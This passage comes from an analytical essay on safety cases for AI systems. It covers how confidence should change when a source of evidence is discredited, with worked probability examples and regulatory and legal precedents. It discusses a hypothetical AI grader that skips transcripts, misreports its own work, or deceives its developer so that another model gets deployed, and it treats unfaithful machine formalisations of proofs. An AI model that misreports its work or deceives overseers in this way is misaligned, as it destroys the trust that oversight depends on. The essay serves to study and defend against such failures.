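Here, even a source whose report counts against its own claim provides only weak evidence against that claim. Confidence in C1 falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so C1 is as likely to be true as false and remains unsupported.

### When the claim is about the source

A discovery can also be evidence against a claim in its own right while it removes a report that supported the claim. This happens when the claim concerns the discredited AI or a model derived from it. Write D for the discovery and E for the report. The odds on a claim C after both are

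odds(C) × [P(D | C) / P(D | not C)] × [P(E | C and D) / P(E | not C and D)].

The first ratio measures how strongly the discovery itself bears on the claim, and it is 1 for a defeater that only undercuts. The second measures how strongly the report still supports the claim once the assessor knows about the discovery, and a defeater that only rebuts leaves it unchanged. When a discovery both undercuts and rebuts, the assessor has to change both ratios. Keeping them separate keeps her from counting the same effect twice.

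In the invented case, the developer made Model B by training Model A further. The grades turned out to contain no information, so the second ratio is 1. The first ratio depends on why Model A skipped the transcripts. The figures below are hypothetical judgements by one assessor.

| Why Model A skipped the transcripts | How much likelier this is if C1 is false | Confidence in C1 |
|---|---|---|
| The software cut off long transcripts | No likelier | 0.60 |
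| Model A learned that a quick pass scores well | 1.25 times | 0.55 |
| Model A was trying to get Model B deployed | 2 times | 0.43 |

A software fault is no evidence about Model B's character, and a habit of careless grading is only weak evidence. An ancestor's willingness to deceive the developer is more worrying, and it leaves the assessor thinking that C1 is more likely false than true. The undercutting is identical in all three rows, so the results differ only because of what each explanation suggests about Model B.

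When an AI vouches for itself, discovering that it has lied lowers confidence nearly all by rebutting the claim, and very little by undercutting the AI's testimony. Suppose the claim is that Model A never misreports its own work, and the evidence is that Model A agreed when asked. An honest model might agree 99% of the time and a dishonest one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, which would raise a confidence of 0.60 only to 0.61. A confirmed case of deliberate misreporting removes that extra 0.01, but it also refutes the claim outright, because the claim allowed no exceptions.

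By the same reasoning, different parts of a self-interested review deserve different weights. Mythos 5, for example, both praised and criticised Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. A reviewer inclined to protect its own family of models would be likely to give the praise and less likely to give the criticisms, so the criticisms would keep more of their weight if Mythos 5 were later discredited for favouring Claude models.

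### Contrary evidence that the source had outweighed

Once a discredited report is removed, evidence already in the file can also make a claim look false. Suppose a human reviewer read a sample of the transcripts and reported that Model B broke the rules too often. The reviewer is less thorough than a sound grader, and would report this 20% of the time if C1 is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is one-third.

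While the assessor trusted Model A, the two reports together gave odds of 1.5 × 9.5 × 1/3 = 4.75, or a confidence of 0.83. She could reasonably treat the reviewer's finding as a probable mistake. Once Model A's report is worth nothing, the odds are 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, and her confidence drops to 0.33. (Both figures assume that the two graders' errors are independent.)

Confidence falls further than it would have if Model A had been the only source, and it ends well below 0.60. The discovery about Model A is still only an undercutting defeater, while the reviewer's report rebuts C1. The assessor should record the two separately because they require different investigations. She also has to search the file for contrary findings that somebody dismissed because of Model A's work, since possibly nobody has looked at them again.

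A well-documented case from medicine involves hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors gave to critically ill patients to restore their blood volume. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, published many trials of such fluids before journals retracted much of his work for misconduct. In a 2013 meta-analysis in *JAMA*, Zarychanski and colleagues pooled randomized trials comparing the starch with other fluids, and calculated the result with and without seven trials by Boldt.

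| | Patients | Risk of death with the starch, relative to other fluids | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Boldt's seven trials | 10,880 | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Without them | 10,290 | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.17 |

Boldt's trials contributed only 590 patients, about 5% of the total. Without them, the interval no longer included 1.00, the value for no difference, and the analysis linked the starch to a higher death rate. Excluding the trials therefore removed some of the support for the claim that the starch was as safe as the alternatives, and also made the evidence of harm from the remaining trials clearer.

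Removing Boldt's trials changed the estimate only slightly, and the remaining trials had pointed towards harm all along. The weight of the evidence changed more. On a rough normal approximation, the pooled result with his trials was about 5 times as probable if the starch raised the death rate by 10% as if it had no effect. Without them, it was about 20 times as probable. The evidence for harm had therefore strengthened by a factor of about four, but an assessor who checked only whether the result was statistically significant would have seen a sudden reversal.

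We can't tell from Boldt's case alone how often removing a bad source changes the answer. A 2025 *BMJ* study by Xu and colleagues gives a better idea. They started from 1,330 retracted trials, found 847 systematic reviews that had included such trials in their calculations, and reran 3,902 meta-analyses without them.

| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The pooled effect changed direction | 8.4% |
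| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Most of the conclusions therefore held up, at least by these measures. The effect changed direction in about one case in twelve, which is the outcome most like finding contrary evidence. But the reversed effect may have been tiny, so a change of direction isn't always evidence against the original conclusion.

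These rates would be a poor guide to an AI safety case. A meta-analysis usually combines trials from several research groups, so one retraction leaves the others in place. Xu and colleagues found that removal had a larger effect when a meta-analysis contained fewer studies. In a safety case, one AI system may have graded all the evidence for a claim, as Model A did for C1. Once its work is removed, the assessor can recalculate only from their starting confidence and any contrary findings that people had set aside.

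### What survives the case against numerical confidence

Safety specialists have reason to be wary of figures such as 0.84. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, six used Dempster–Shafer theory (which gives uncertainty a value separate from belief and disbelief) or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. For nine of the twelve, Graydon and Holloway constructed an example that gave an implausible result. For two of the other three, the original papers had no worked example that they could adapt.

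Several of the techniques let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example, a safety case covered 21 hazards, and the technique scored the sufficiency of its top claim at 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the score dropped only to 0.765. When they instead left that evidence alone and added a poor operating history, it dropped to 0.777. In both cases the technique still rated the argument as acceptable.

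The way an analyst divides up the hazards could affect the score more than the evidence does. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the hazards as one, the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. Another technique gave 90% confidence that the system was safe with almost complete trust in the analysis that had identified the hazards, and 86% with almost complete distrust.

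They also found little evidence that any of the techniques worked. The best support was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. No one had a trustworthy source for the input numbers the techniques needed, and few of the papers explained how to use the result to make a decision. A reader who learns that confidence is 80% cannot tell whether that is too little, barely enough or plenty. Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust a precise figure more than an equally uncertain opinion expressed in words.

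Some of this applies to the calculations for C1. The developer could measure how often Model A misses violations by giving it transcripts with known violations, but the 0.60 and the 20% are personal judgements. Because T depends on all three claims, averaging the assessor's confidence in them can also understate how far confidence in T should fall. Suppose the assessor's confidence is 0.93 in C1, 0.95 in C2 and 0.99 in C3. If confidence in C1 falls to 0.60, the average falls only from 0.96 to 0.85. But if the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true falls from 0.87 to 0.56.

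Graydon and Holloway object to techniques that turn a whole safety case into a number and to decisions that rest on that number, but they do not claim that probability theory is wrong. Several conclusions about a discredited source don't need such a number. If the source's report did not depend on the facts, confidence returns to its starting point, whatever that was. If the assessor only suspects this, confidence falls to somewhere between its level before the discovery and the starting point. Confidence falls below the starting point only if the discovery is itself evidence against the claim, the source was more likely to give its report when the claim was false, or the report had been outweighing contrary evidence. An assessor with no figures can still ask which of these cases applies.

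Bloomfield and Rushby also deny that a single measurement can capture confidence in a case, but they still find numbers useful. They assign probabilities to a case's claims only after the argument has passed a yes-or-no check for soundness, which a case with an unresolved defeater would fail. This prevents a high score elsewhere from concealing the damage to C1. They also value the questions that people must answer to do the calculation. Good's measure requires an assessor to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which people building a case for the claim may never have considered.

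When an assessor uses figures, she can avoid false precision by trying a range of them. Suppose she is unsure whether her starting confidence in C1 should be 0.40 or 0.75, and whether the chance that Model A passes everything is 10% or 50%. Her final confidence could then be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94. Although that range is wide, every value in it is too low if she had decided in advance that C1 needs a confidence of at least 0.95.

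## What assessors must do while a claim is unsupported

C1 and T may stay unsupported for months while somebody reliable regrades the transcripts, and Model B could be at work in real offices for all of that time. The three-valued rules identify which claims are still open. An assessor also has to decide who may go on acting as if those claims were true. She has five duties:

1. Mark the claim unsupported, with the date and the reason, wherever it appears.
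2. Tell everyone who relied on it, including teams that reused the evidence in other safety cases.
3. Decide which uses of the system may continue, and under what restrictions.
4. Set a deadline for new evidence, and say in advance what will happen if nobody meets it.
5. Watch for signs that the claim is false.

This is roughly the order in which to start them, except that the watching should begin at once.

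Drug regulators have had to do all this publicly. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), a talk by a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, lists six research companies whose data the agency has warned drug makers about since 2011.

### The FDA and Synapse Labs

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a medicine has to show that the body absorbs the active ingredient from the copy about as fast and about as completely as from the original. Products that pass this test are called bioequivalent. Drug makers often pay contract laboratories to run the studies, and Synapse Labs in Pune, India, was one such laboratory.

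In February 2024, the FDA asked Synapse to explain suspicious results in five studies. Some volunteers had almost identical drug concentrations in their blood at nearly every time point, which normal differences between people should have prevented. Synapse answered that its other studies were clean, and that some of the five still passed when it left out the suspicious volunteers. The FDA replied that this did not explain how the results had come about, and it rejected every study Synapse had conducted. An assessor who can't find out why Model A skipped transcripts is in a similar position. Without knowing the cause, she has no reason to think the problem is limited to the transcripts she knows about.

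The agency then carried out all five duties. It marked the claim by changing the rating of the affected generics to "BX". According to its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), this rating means the data are insufficient to determine whether the generic is equivalent to the brand-name drug. It does not mean that the two differ. The rating is therefore a label for "unsupported" that pharmacists and patients can look up.

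The FDA told the drug makers by letter and everyone else by public notice. It could not publish a list of the drugs that depended on Synapse, because which laboratory a company used is confidential. Patients could look up the rating of their own medicine, but a BX rating did not show that the drug depended on Synapse, since many drugs have that rating for other reasons. AI developers may also have to keep the failed source confidential, but they can still tell customers which claim has lost its support.

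Generics already on the market kept their approval, and doctors could still prescribe them, but the FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the brand-name drug. Automatic substitution was the use that depended most on the discredited studies, because a pharmacist swaps one product for the other solely on the claim that they are equivalent. A doctor whose patient is already doing well on the generic has another reason to continue prescribing it.

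The FDA gave the makers of approved generics 30 days to submit a plan. They could repeat the studies at another laboratory and submit the results within a year, or ask the FDA to withdraw the approval. Companies with approved new drugs also had 30 days. The *Information Request* drafted for them warned that the FDA might begin proceedings to withdraw approval if they did not respond. Companies had to repeat only the studies that were essential for approval.

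The FDA was also examining reports of side effects and of generics that did not work as well as the original, and had found no sign of a safety problem. This is some reassurance, though probably not much, because if a patient absorbs slightly too little of a drug, the doctor may conclude that the illness is getting worse and never report the drug.

Synapse's own files contained hints that some of the equivalence claims were false. In one study, Synapse had replaced valid measurements with new ones, and the study would have failed on the originals. Another study measured iron in the blood of four groups of volunteers. The first three groups together averaged 25% more iron with the test product and failed the criteria. The study passed only when Synapse added the fourth group, whose average was 17% lower with the test product. These findings are better treated as a reason to watch or retest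 those drugs first than as rebutting defeaters. A failed study means that two drugs were not shown to be similar enough, which does not prove that they differ, and these measurements came from a laboratory whose data the FDA had just rejected.

Evidence from other laboratories is more informative. Ren describes a case in which FDA reviewers went through every application that had used a suspect laboratory, which Ren does not name, and compared the results with studies of the same products done elsewhere. Some products had failed at another laboratory and then passed at the suspect one with fewer volunteers. The assessor of Model B can similarly look for transcripts, pilot studies or customer complaints that somebody other than Model A has examined.

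### Fabricated data and doubtful methods at Raptim

The FDA does not always reject everything a discredited laboratory has produced. In March 2025, it announced that it would reject all laboratory studies by Raptim Research, in Navi Mumbai, but would consider the company's studies on human volunteers case by case.

The laboratory studies measured how much of a drug passed through pieces of donated skin. The FDA wrote to Raptim that skin from different donors, in different studies for different companies, had given nearly identical results. These matches were very hard to explain, because Raptim had divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces, and in these studies even results from the same donor often varied considerably. The FDA concluded that Raptim had created false data, and that the agency therefore had "no reason to believe" that any of the company's laboratory data were reliable.

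It objected to the method used in the human studies. Raptim had thrown out valid measurements and repeated them under loose rules, which could let a laboratory keep testing until it got the result it wanted. A drug maker that had relied on one of these studies could explain why the data were still usable, reanalyse the samples, or run a new study.

Assessors should treat a source that deceives differently from one that is error-prone. If Model A passed transcripts so that Model B would be deployed, the developer should discard all its grades. If the software only cut off long transcripts, the developer may be able to show that the grades for short ones are still reliable.

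The FDA may have been too generous. The same company ran both kinds of study, and a manager who tolerates invented skin data might tolerate invented blood data. The FDA seems to have seen this risk, since it told Raptim to report whether anyone responsible could still influence either kind of study. But repeating a human study exposes more volunteers to a drug, which is a good reason to try to save the existing one. The FDA also checked that other manufacturers could supply enough of the affected drugs.

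### The same laboratory in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) dealt with Synapse a few months before the FDA did. According to its notice on the case, *Synapse*, EMA also found no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. It still recommended that the EU suspend most of them until their makers supplied better data, and the European Commission made the recommendation binding in May 2024.

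There were two exceptions. Medicines with enough evidence from other sources kept their authorisations, including one that EMA added after a second review. If a medicine was critical, for instance because patients had no alternative, national authorities could postpone its suspension for up to two years, but its maker still had to submit new data within one year.

Both agencies thought that the equivalence claims had lost their support but that nobody had shown them to be false. In the US the affected generics stayed on sale with a restriction, while in the EU they came off the market unless patients needed them. The right interim decision depends not only on the status of the claim but also on what happens to people if the assessor stops something that was safe or continues something that was not.

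### The Post Office Horizon appeals

In England, the Post Office used to prosecute the people who ran its branches when Horizon, its accounting system, recorded more cash than the branch held. Courts convicted them of theft, fraud or false accounting, and many went to prison. Horizon turned out to have bugs that could produce a shortfall when no money was missing. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered 42 of these convictions, quashing 39 and upholding three.

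The central question in each appeal was whether the prosecution had needed Horizon's data to be reliable. In *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited* (2022), the court defined a "Horizon case" as one in which that reliability was essential and there was no independent evidence of an actual loss. It quashed five more convictions, even though all five people had pleaded guilty. Many defendants had pleaded guilty without knowing what the Post Office knew about the system, and the court thought that many may have felt they had no real alternative.

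Wendy Cousins was one of the three whose convictions stood. The prosecution said that she had claimed for benefit cheques that never existed and had put others through twice. It relied on signatures, date stamps, customers' habits, and the number of pouches of cheques that had arrived for processing. An investigator had also used figures from Horizon, but the Court of Appeal found that the case did not depend on the system's reliability. Another of the three, Stanley Fell, had said in his defence statement that he used Post Office money to keep his shop running, and his file also contained Horizon figures. For both, the court asked in effect whether the conclusion would stand without the discredited source, which is what an assessor asks about T and claim D.

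The legal ground in these appeals was abuse of process. The court found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and had failed to investigate them or tell the defendants about them, which made a fair trial impossible. It was enough that there was a material risk that a bug had caused the shortfall in each branch, without proof that one had, and that the prosecution had no other evidence that money was missing. The appeals therefore do not establish that every decision based on a discredited source is void.

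### Who bears the burden of proof, and what mistakes cost

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, so a defendant goes free if the evidence collapses. A drug maker has to show that its generic is equivalent to the original drug. In a letter to companies that had used Raptim's laboratory data, the FDA said that unless they showed this, it could not conclude that a generic would have the same effect as the original. Hiring a laboratory does not shift that burden, because the FDA holds drug makers responsible for the integrity of their data (*Notifications on Data Integrity*).

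The Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as a certain loss and expected the accused to prove otherwise, which the court called an attempt to reverse the burden of proof. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it learns that Model A skipped the transcripts and then asks its critics to show that Model B is dangerous.

In both the criminal and the drug cases, the burden was on the party that had relied on the bad evidence. Yet the convictions were quashed outright, while the American generics stayed on sale. The harm a mistake would do explains most of the difference. An unsound conviction harms the person for as long as it stands, and criminal courts would rather free some guilty people than punish innocent ones. Taking away a medicine can hurt patients, and the FDA warned in its Raptim notice that stopping a drug is sometimes dangerous. The chance of getting new evidence also matters.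 A drug maker can repeat a study within a year, but probably nobody can now establish how much cash a village post office held in 2004.

A simple calculation shows how costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, H the harm from continuing to use it if it is, and S the cost of stopping if it is in fact safe. Continuing has the lower expected cost when

pH < (1 − p)S, or equivalently p < S / (S + H).

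If an accident would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, continuing makes sense only when p is below 1%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. An assessor who is 60% confident that Model B is safe, so that p is 0.40, should let it continue only if H is less than 1.5 times S. If she can add a restriction that prevents 95% of the harm and has little downside, she can let it continue as long as H is less than 30 times S. This is why regulators look for options between leaving a product alone and withdrawing it.

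The calculation is weak because it depends on an estimate of p, and the developer, who usually knows the most about p, also usually gains the most from a low estimate. Putting the burden of proof on the developer protects against this, because it can't keep a permission just by guessing that its system is probably fine.

### An AI system before deployment, after it, and in internal use

If Model B is not yet in use, the developer should not deploy it while T is unsupported. The developer loses some revenue, and customers wait for a product they have never depended on, so S is fairly small. EMA likewise would not approve applications that relied only on Synapse, though it allowed exceptions for critical medicines already in use. The best argument for deploying anyway is that Model B might do a lot of good in the meantime. This is more persuasive for a system that diagnoses cancer than for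 one that does office work, but even the cancer system could start with a small supervised trial.

If companies already use Model B, the developer can copy the FDA and remove the permission that depends most on C1. For an office agent, this is probably the permission to act without asking. Customers could keep using Model B for drafting and searching, provided that it works on copies of their files and a person approves each change. Claim D covers this arrangement, and none of the evidence for it depends on Model A. The developer should also tell customers why it made the change, because employees who think the approvals are a formality will soon approve changes without checking them.

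The deadline needs to be shorter than the FDA's. A year is reasonable for a drug that people may take for decades, but a developer could replace Model B within months and never have to supply the missing evidence. A few weeks to regrade the transcripts would be better, with Model B withdrawn if the developer misses the deadline. Releasing a successor should not end the developer's duty if the successor's safety case reuses C1.

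Internal use is the hardest of the three to police because there are no customers to notify and outsiders may never learn that a claim has lost its support. Many people can also have internal access, as when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on platforms that about 50,000 people could use. If Model B writes training code or grades other models, its faults could reach systems that the developer later sells. While T is unsupported, the developer should therefore stop using Model B as a source of evidence for other safety cases and limit its access to training code and security controls. Someone who does not answer to the team that built Model B should decide when to lift these limits, so that the people who want to use the system are not the only ones judging it.

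### When "unsupported" works like "false"

Some decisions are the same whether a claim is unsupported or false. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* points out that this happens when the top claim is about what the argument establishes, not about the system itself.

Regulators and courts often act on claims about what has been demonstrated. The FDA told makers of new drugs that Synapse's data were "inadequate to support continued approval". The claim that a drug was equivalent was therefore unsupported, so it was false that the company had demonstrated equivalence. Likewise, once Horizon is discredited, it may still be uncertain what happened to the money in a branch, but it is certain that the prosecution failed to prove theft.

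So when an assessor reports on Model B, she should say both that the developer has not shown that it is safe enough to deploy and that we do not know whether it is. The person who signs off on deployment may need only the first statement, but the engineers need the second so that they know to look for evidence rather than for a fault to repair.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For its most capable models, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include developments that undermine the validity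 of the tests the developer relied on. An undercutting defeater can therefore trigger the duty to update even if the model has not misbehaved.

The code also allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Because this requirement depends on what the signatory has determined, here too an unsupported safety claim has much the same effect as a false one. Once Model A's grades are discredited, a signatory could not keep Model B on the market just because nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

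The code sets weaker deadlines than the FDA does. A signatory must finish the update within a reasonable time and then give it to the AI Office within five business days. Nothing defines how long a "reasonable" time is, so an assessor who wants a date for the update will have to set one herself.

Each signatory must also maintain a safety framework, which is its general policy for assessing and managing risk. It must reassess the framework if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that it has not been following the framework. Repeated errors, such as Anthropic's exposure of chains of thought to reward code, could call into question the framework as well as a single model's risk report.

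### Relying on withdrawn evidence

People often keep believing something after learning that their evidence for it was worthless. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores that the experimenters had fixed beforehand. Even after being told that the scores had nothing to do with their answers, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores rated theirs. The scores were like Model A's grades for transcripts it had not read. The announcement was a pure undercutting defeater, but it did not fully undo the scores' effect on what students believed. That effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them.

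Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the materials to explain the fire, though they did so less when the correction came with another possible cause. The readers were not safety assessors, who may be more careful, but there's little reason to think assessors are immune to this effect. A notice that withdraws Model A's grades will probably work better if it also explains why Model A skipped the transcripts.

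In an organisation, a discredited source may also have produced its own good record. In 2010, a Post Office manager wrote an internal report that defended Horizon partly by citing the company's successful prosecutions, which Horizon's data had made possible. Later, the Post Office could argue that no earlier challenge to the system had succeeded, though it had withheld the information a challenge would have needed. A developer could make the same circular argument if it defended Model B by citing a year of clean weekly reports that Model A had also graded.

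The 2010 report also discussed an independent review of Horizon. It warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that every prosecution would have to stop if the company seemed to doubt its own system. The Post Office did not appoint independent investigators for another two years. In one of the cases in *Hawkes*, the Post Office's lawyers tried to save money by telling a witness not to analyse a branch's detailed logs. He still stated, without having examined them, that Horizon would record the data accurately.

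### Treating the claim as disproved

The opposite mistake is to treat the loss of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. For example, in Wendy Cousins's appeal, a forensic accountant suggested that a bug in Horizon might have created the extra cheque payments, since a judge had found that the system had bugs, including one that produced phantom transactions. Under cross-examination, he accepted that this was speculation. The court noted that engineers had fixed the phantom-transaction bug in 2001. It also reasoned that if Horizon had recorded payments she never made, there would have been extra cash in her till, and she had not reported any.

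For Model B, this mistake would do practical harm. Engineers might retrain it to remove a fault that nobody has found. Retraining could introduce a real fault and would make the existing transcripts less relevant to the new version. Customers might switch to another agent with an even weaker safety case. Patients could do something similar if they took a BX rating to mean that their medicine does not work. The FDA told patients not to change their treatment without consulting a health care professional.

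Treating every discredited grader like a proven hazard would also discourage developers from looking for problems. A developer with suspicions about Model A would do better commercially to leave the logs unread. The Post Office had this kind of worry about a review. Reassuring the company that its prosecutions could continue would have been wrong, because people were going to prison. But in a case like Model B's, where a restriction can prevent most of the harm, an assessor can offer a milder response to a developer that reports the problem promptly. Where she can't, someone other than the developer needs the power to open the logs.

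## Re-establishing a claim without the discredited source

To restore C1, the developer of Model B needs support for it that does not depend on Model A. The developer can check Model A's output mechanically, have people regrade the transcripts, or repeat the test with another source. If none of these is practical, the developer can replace the argument for T with one that does not use C1. All of these options still require the assessor to take something on trust.

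| Route | Main cost | What the assessor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check the output mechanically | Putting the claim into a form that a program can check | The checking program, and the judgement that the formal statement means what the claim means |
| Regrade the preserved raw data | Readers' time: about 500 hours for 2,995 transcripts at ten minutes each | The software that ran the tasks and stored the results, the choice of tasks, and the new graders |
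| Repeat the work with another source | A new set of test runs as well as new grading | The new source, and any part of the old test design that it reuses |
| Replace the argument | New engineering, and often a less useful system | All the evidence for the new argument |

### Machine-checked proofs

Mechanical checking suits work such as Model A's proof for C3, because a program can accept or reject a proof regardless of who wrote it. Some of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, while others had only a written argument. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the 722 papers relate to 372 open problems, and an unreleased AI model largely produced them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing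 maths problems* (2026) counted Lean proofs for 127 of the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports a figure of about 42% from OpenAI's repository, which counts main results instead of problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), all three withdrawn papers came from the group without Lean proofs. Such an error would be expected in that group, since Lean rejects steps that do not follow. The withdrawals left the results unsupported but not refuted, because a wrong sign in a proof is not evidence that the theorem is false.

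Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written the kernel in several languages. People can therefore run a proof through more than one version, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, so only a machine can check it. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it. Someone who completely distrusted Claude could still accept the proof, provided that the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis.

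### How a checked proof can prove the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. It does not check that this is the statement anyone had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) attains its maximum. It gives three plausible Lean versions:

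- One is faithful.
- One omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. This makes it false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.
- One is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima. An example of such a statement would be that for every point in the set there is a point where the function is at least as high, which is true of any function because both can be the same point.

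The false version cannot be proved, so Lean will reject any attempted proof of it. But Lean will accept a correct proof of either the trivial version or the faithful one, so someone who knows only that the file passed cannot tell which one was proved.

The same thing could happen to C3. Suppose the property is that the permission checker refuses every action on the prohibited list. If Model A wrote the formal version and left the list empty, the statement would be true of any permission checker, including one that approves everything. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reprints its instructions to an AI that translates written proofs into Lean, which describe this kind of mistake as the most common failure. When the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the AI is supposed to mark the gap with `sorry`, Lean's keyword for a missing proof: "A faithful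 sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) has a similar rule that counts a faithful statement without a proof as progress and requires an unfaithful one to be undone even if it has been proved.

Errors in the original make an unfaithful translation more likely. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for translating an invalid statement into a true one. *LeanSide* (2026) measured how faithfully a system translated students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In some of these cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of the multiplied matrices did not match. Lean could not compile the step as written, so the system fixed it, despite instructions to preserve the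 student's meaning. An assessor most needs the check to work on incorrect steps, where unfaithful translation was about ten times as common.

An assessor also has to know whether she is relying on the theorem or on the written argument for it. In September, OpenAI published a written solution and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two proofs do not correspond. The mismatch is probably not fatal, since Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the argument in the paper. C3 needs only the theorem. But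 if engineers later used Model A's written explanation to decide which parts of the permission checker they could safely change, they would be relying on an argument nobody had checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but an engineer can still check one short statement about one permission checker. She can read the statement and its definitions, then write a useless checker that approves everything and see whether the formal property holds for it. If it does, the proof is no evidence for C3.

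This takes much less time than checking the proof by hand. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier release, in August, in which OpenAI published ten results across 249 pages, with a Lean proof for each. A reader who trusts Lean can concentrate on the formal statements and definitions. Producing the Lean version need not take long either. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it.

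Mechanical checks can test only part of C1. If the rules forbid Model B from deleting certain files, a script can compare the files before and after each task. A script that decides whether an email revealed something confidential would be much harder to write.

### Regrading the transcripts

People can regrade the evidence for C1 because the developer's software, not Model A, ran the 10,000 tasks and recorded the transcripts, which still show what Model B did.

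Regrading can't re-establish a claim if the discredited AI also produced the raw data. Suppose Model A had run the tasks itself and written each transcript from its own account of what happened. Other readers could grade every transcript correctly, but they would learn only what Model A reported, which may not be what happened.

Model A could also have affected the raw data without writing any of it. If it chose the tasks, or played the office workers who instructed Model B, the transcripts may be accurate records of unusually easy situations. If it had permission to delete files, the developer needs to find out whether there were originally more than 10,000 transcripts. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) includes "decoupled evidence" among its design principles for systems that nobody fully understands. For a developer that uses AI graders, this would mean storing the transcripts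 where no grader can change them.

The new readers should not see Model A's grades, since people often keep relying on information after learning that it is worthless. They also need a definition of "prohibited action" that Model A did not write.

### How many transcripts people have to read

If Model B took prohibited actions in exactly 0.1% of tasks, which is C1's limit, the chance of finding no violations in n randomly drawn transcripts would be 0.999^n. For a clean sample to support C1 at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

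n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The smallest sufficient sample is therefore 2,995. At a rate of 0.1%, it should contain about three violations. The table gives the binomial probability of each result at that rate.

| Violations found | Chance of this many or fewer | Chance of this many or more | Status of C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% | Restored at 95% confidence |
| 1 | 20% | 95% | Unsupported |
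| 3 | 65% | 58% | Unsupported |
| 6 | 97% | 8.3% | Unsupported |
| 7 | 99% | 3.3% | Refuted at the 5% level |

If the sample contains one to six violations, the true rate could be above or below the 0.1% limit. One violation in 2,995 is an observed rate of only 0.03%, but a system with a true rate of 0.1% would have one violation or none in about one in five such samples. Seven or more violations would be surprising unless the true rate was above 0.1%.

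"95% confidence" here means that a Model B at or above the limit would produce a clean sample at most one time in 20. The probability that C1 is true also depends on how confident the assessor was before seeing the sample, so it need not be 95%.

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The readers draw the sample at random from all 10,000 transcripts, not just from those that Model A read.
- The tasks are independent of one another and resemble the ones C1 is about. If the developer generated all 10,000 from 100 templates, then 2,995 transcripts may contain little more information than 100.
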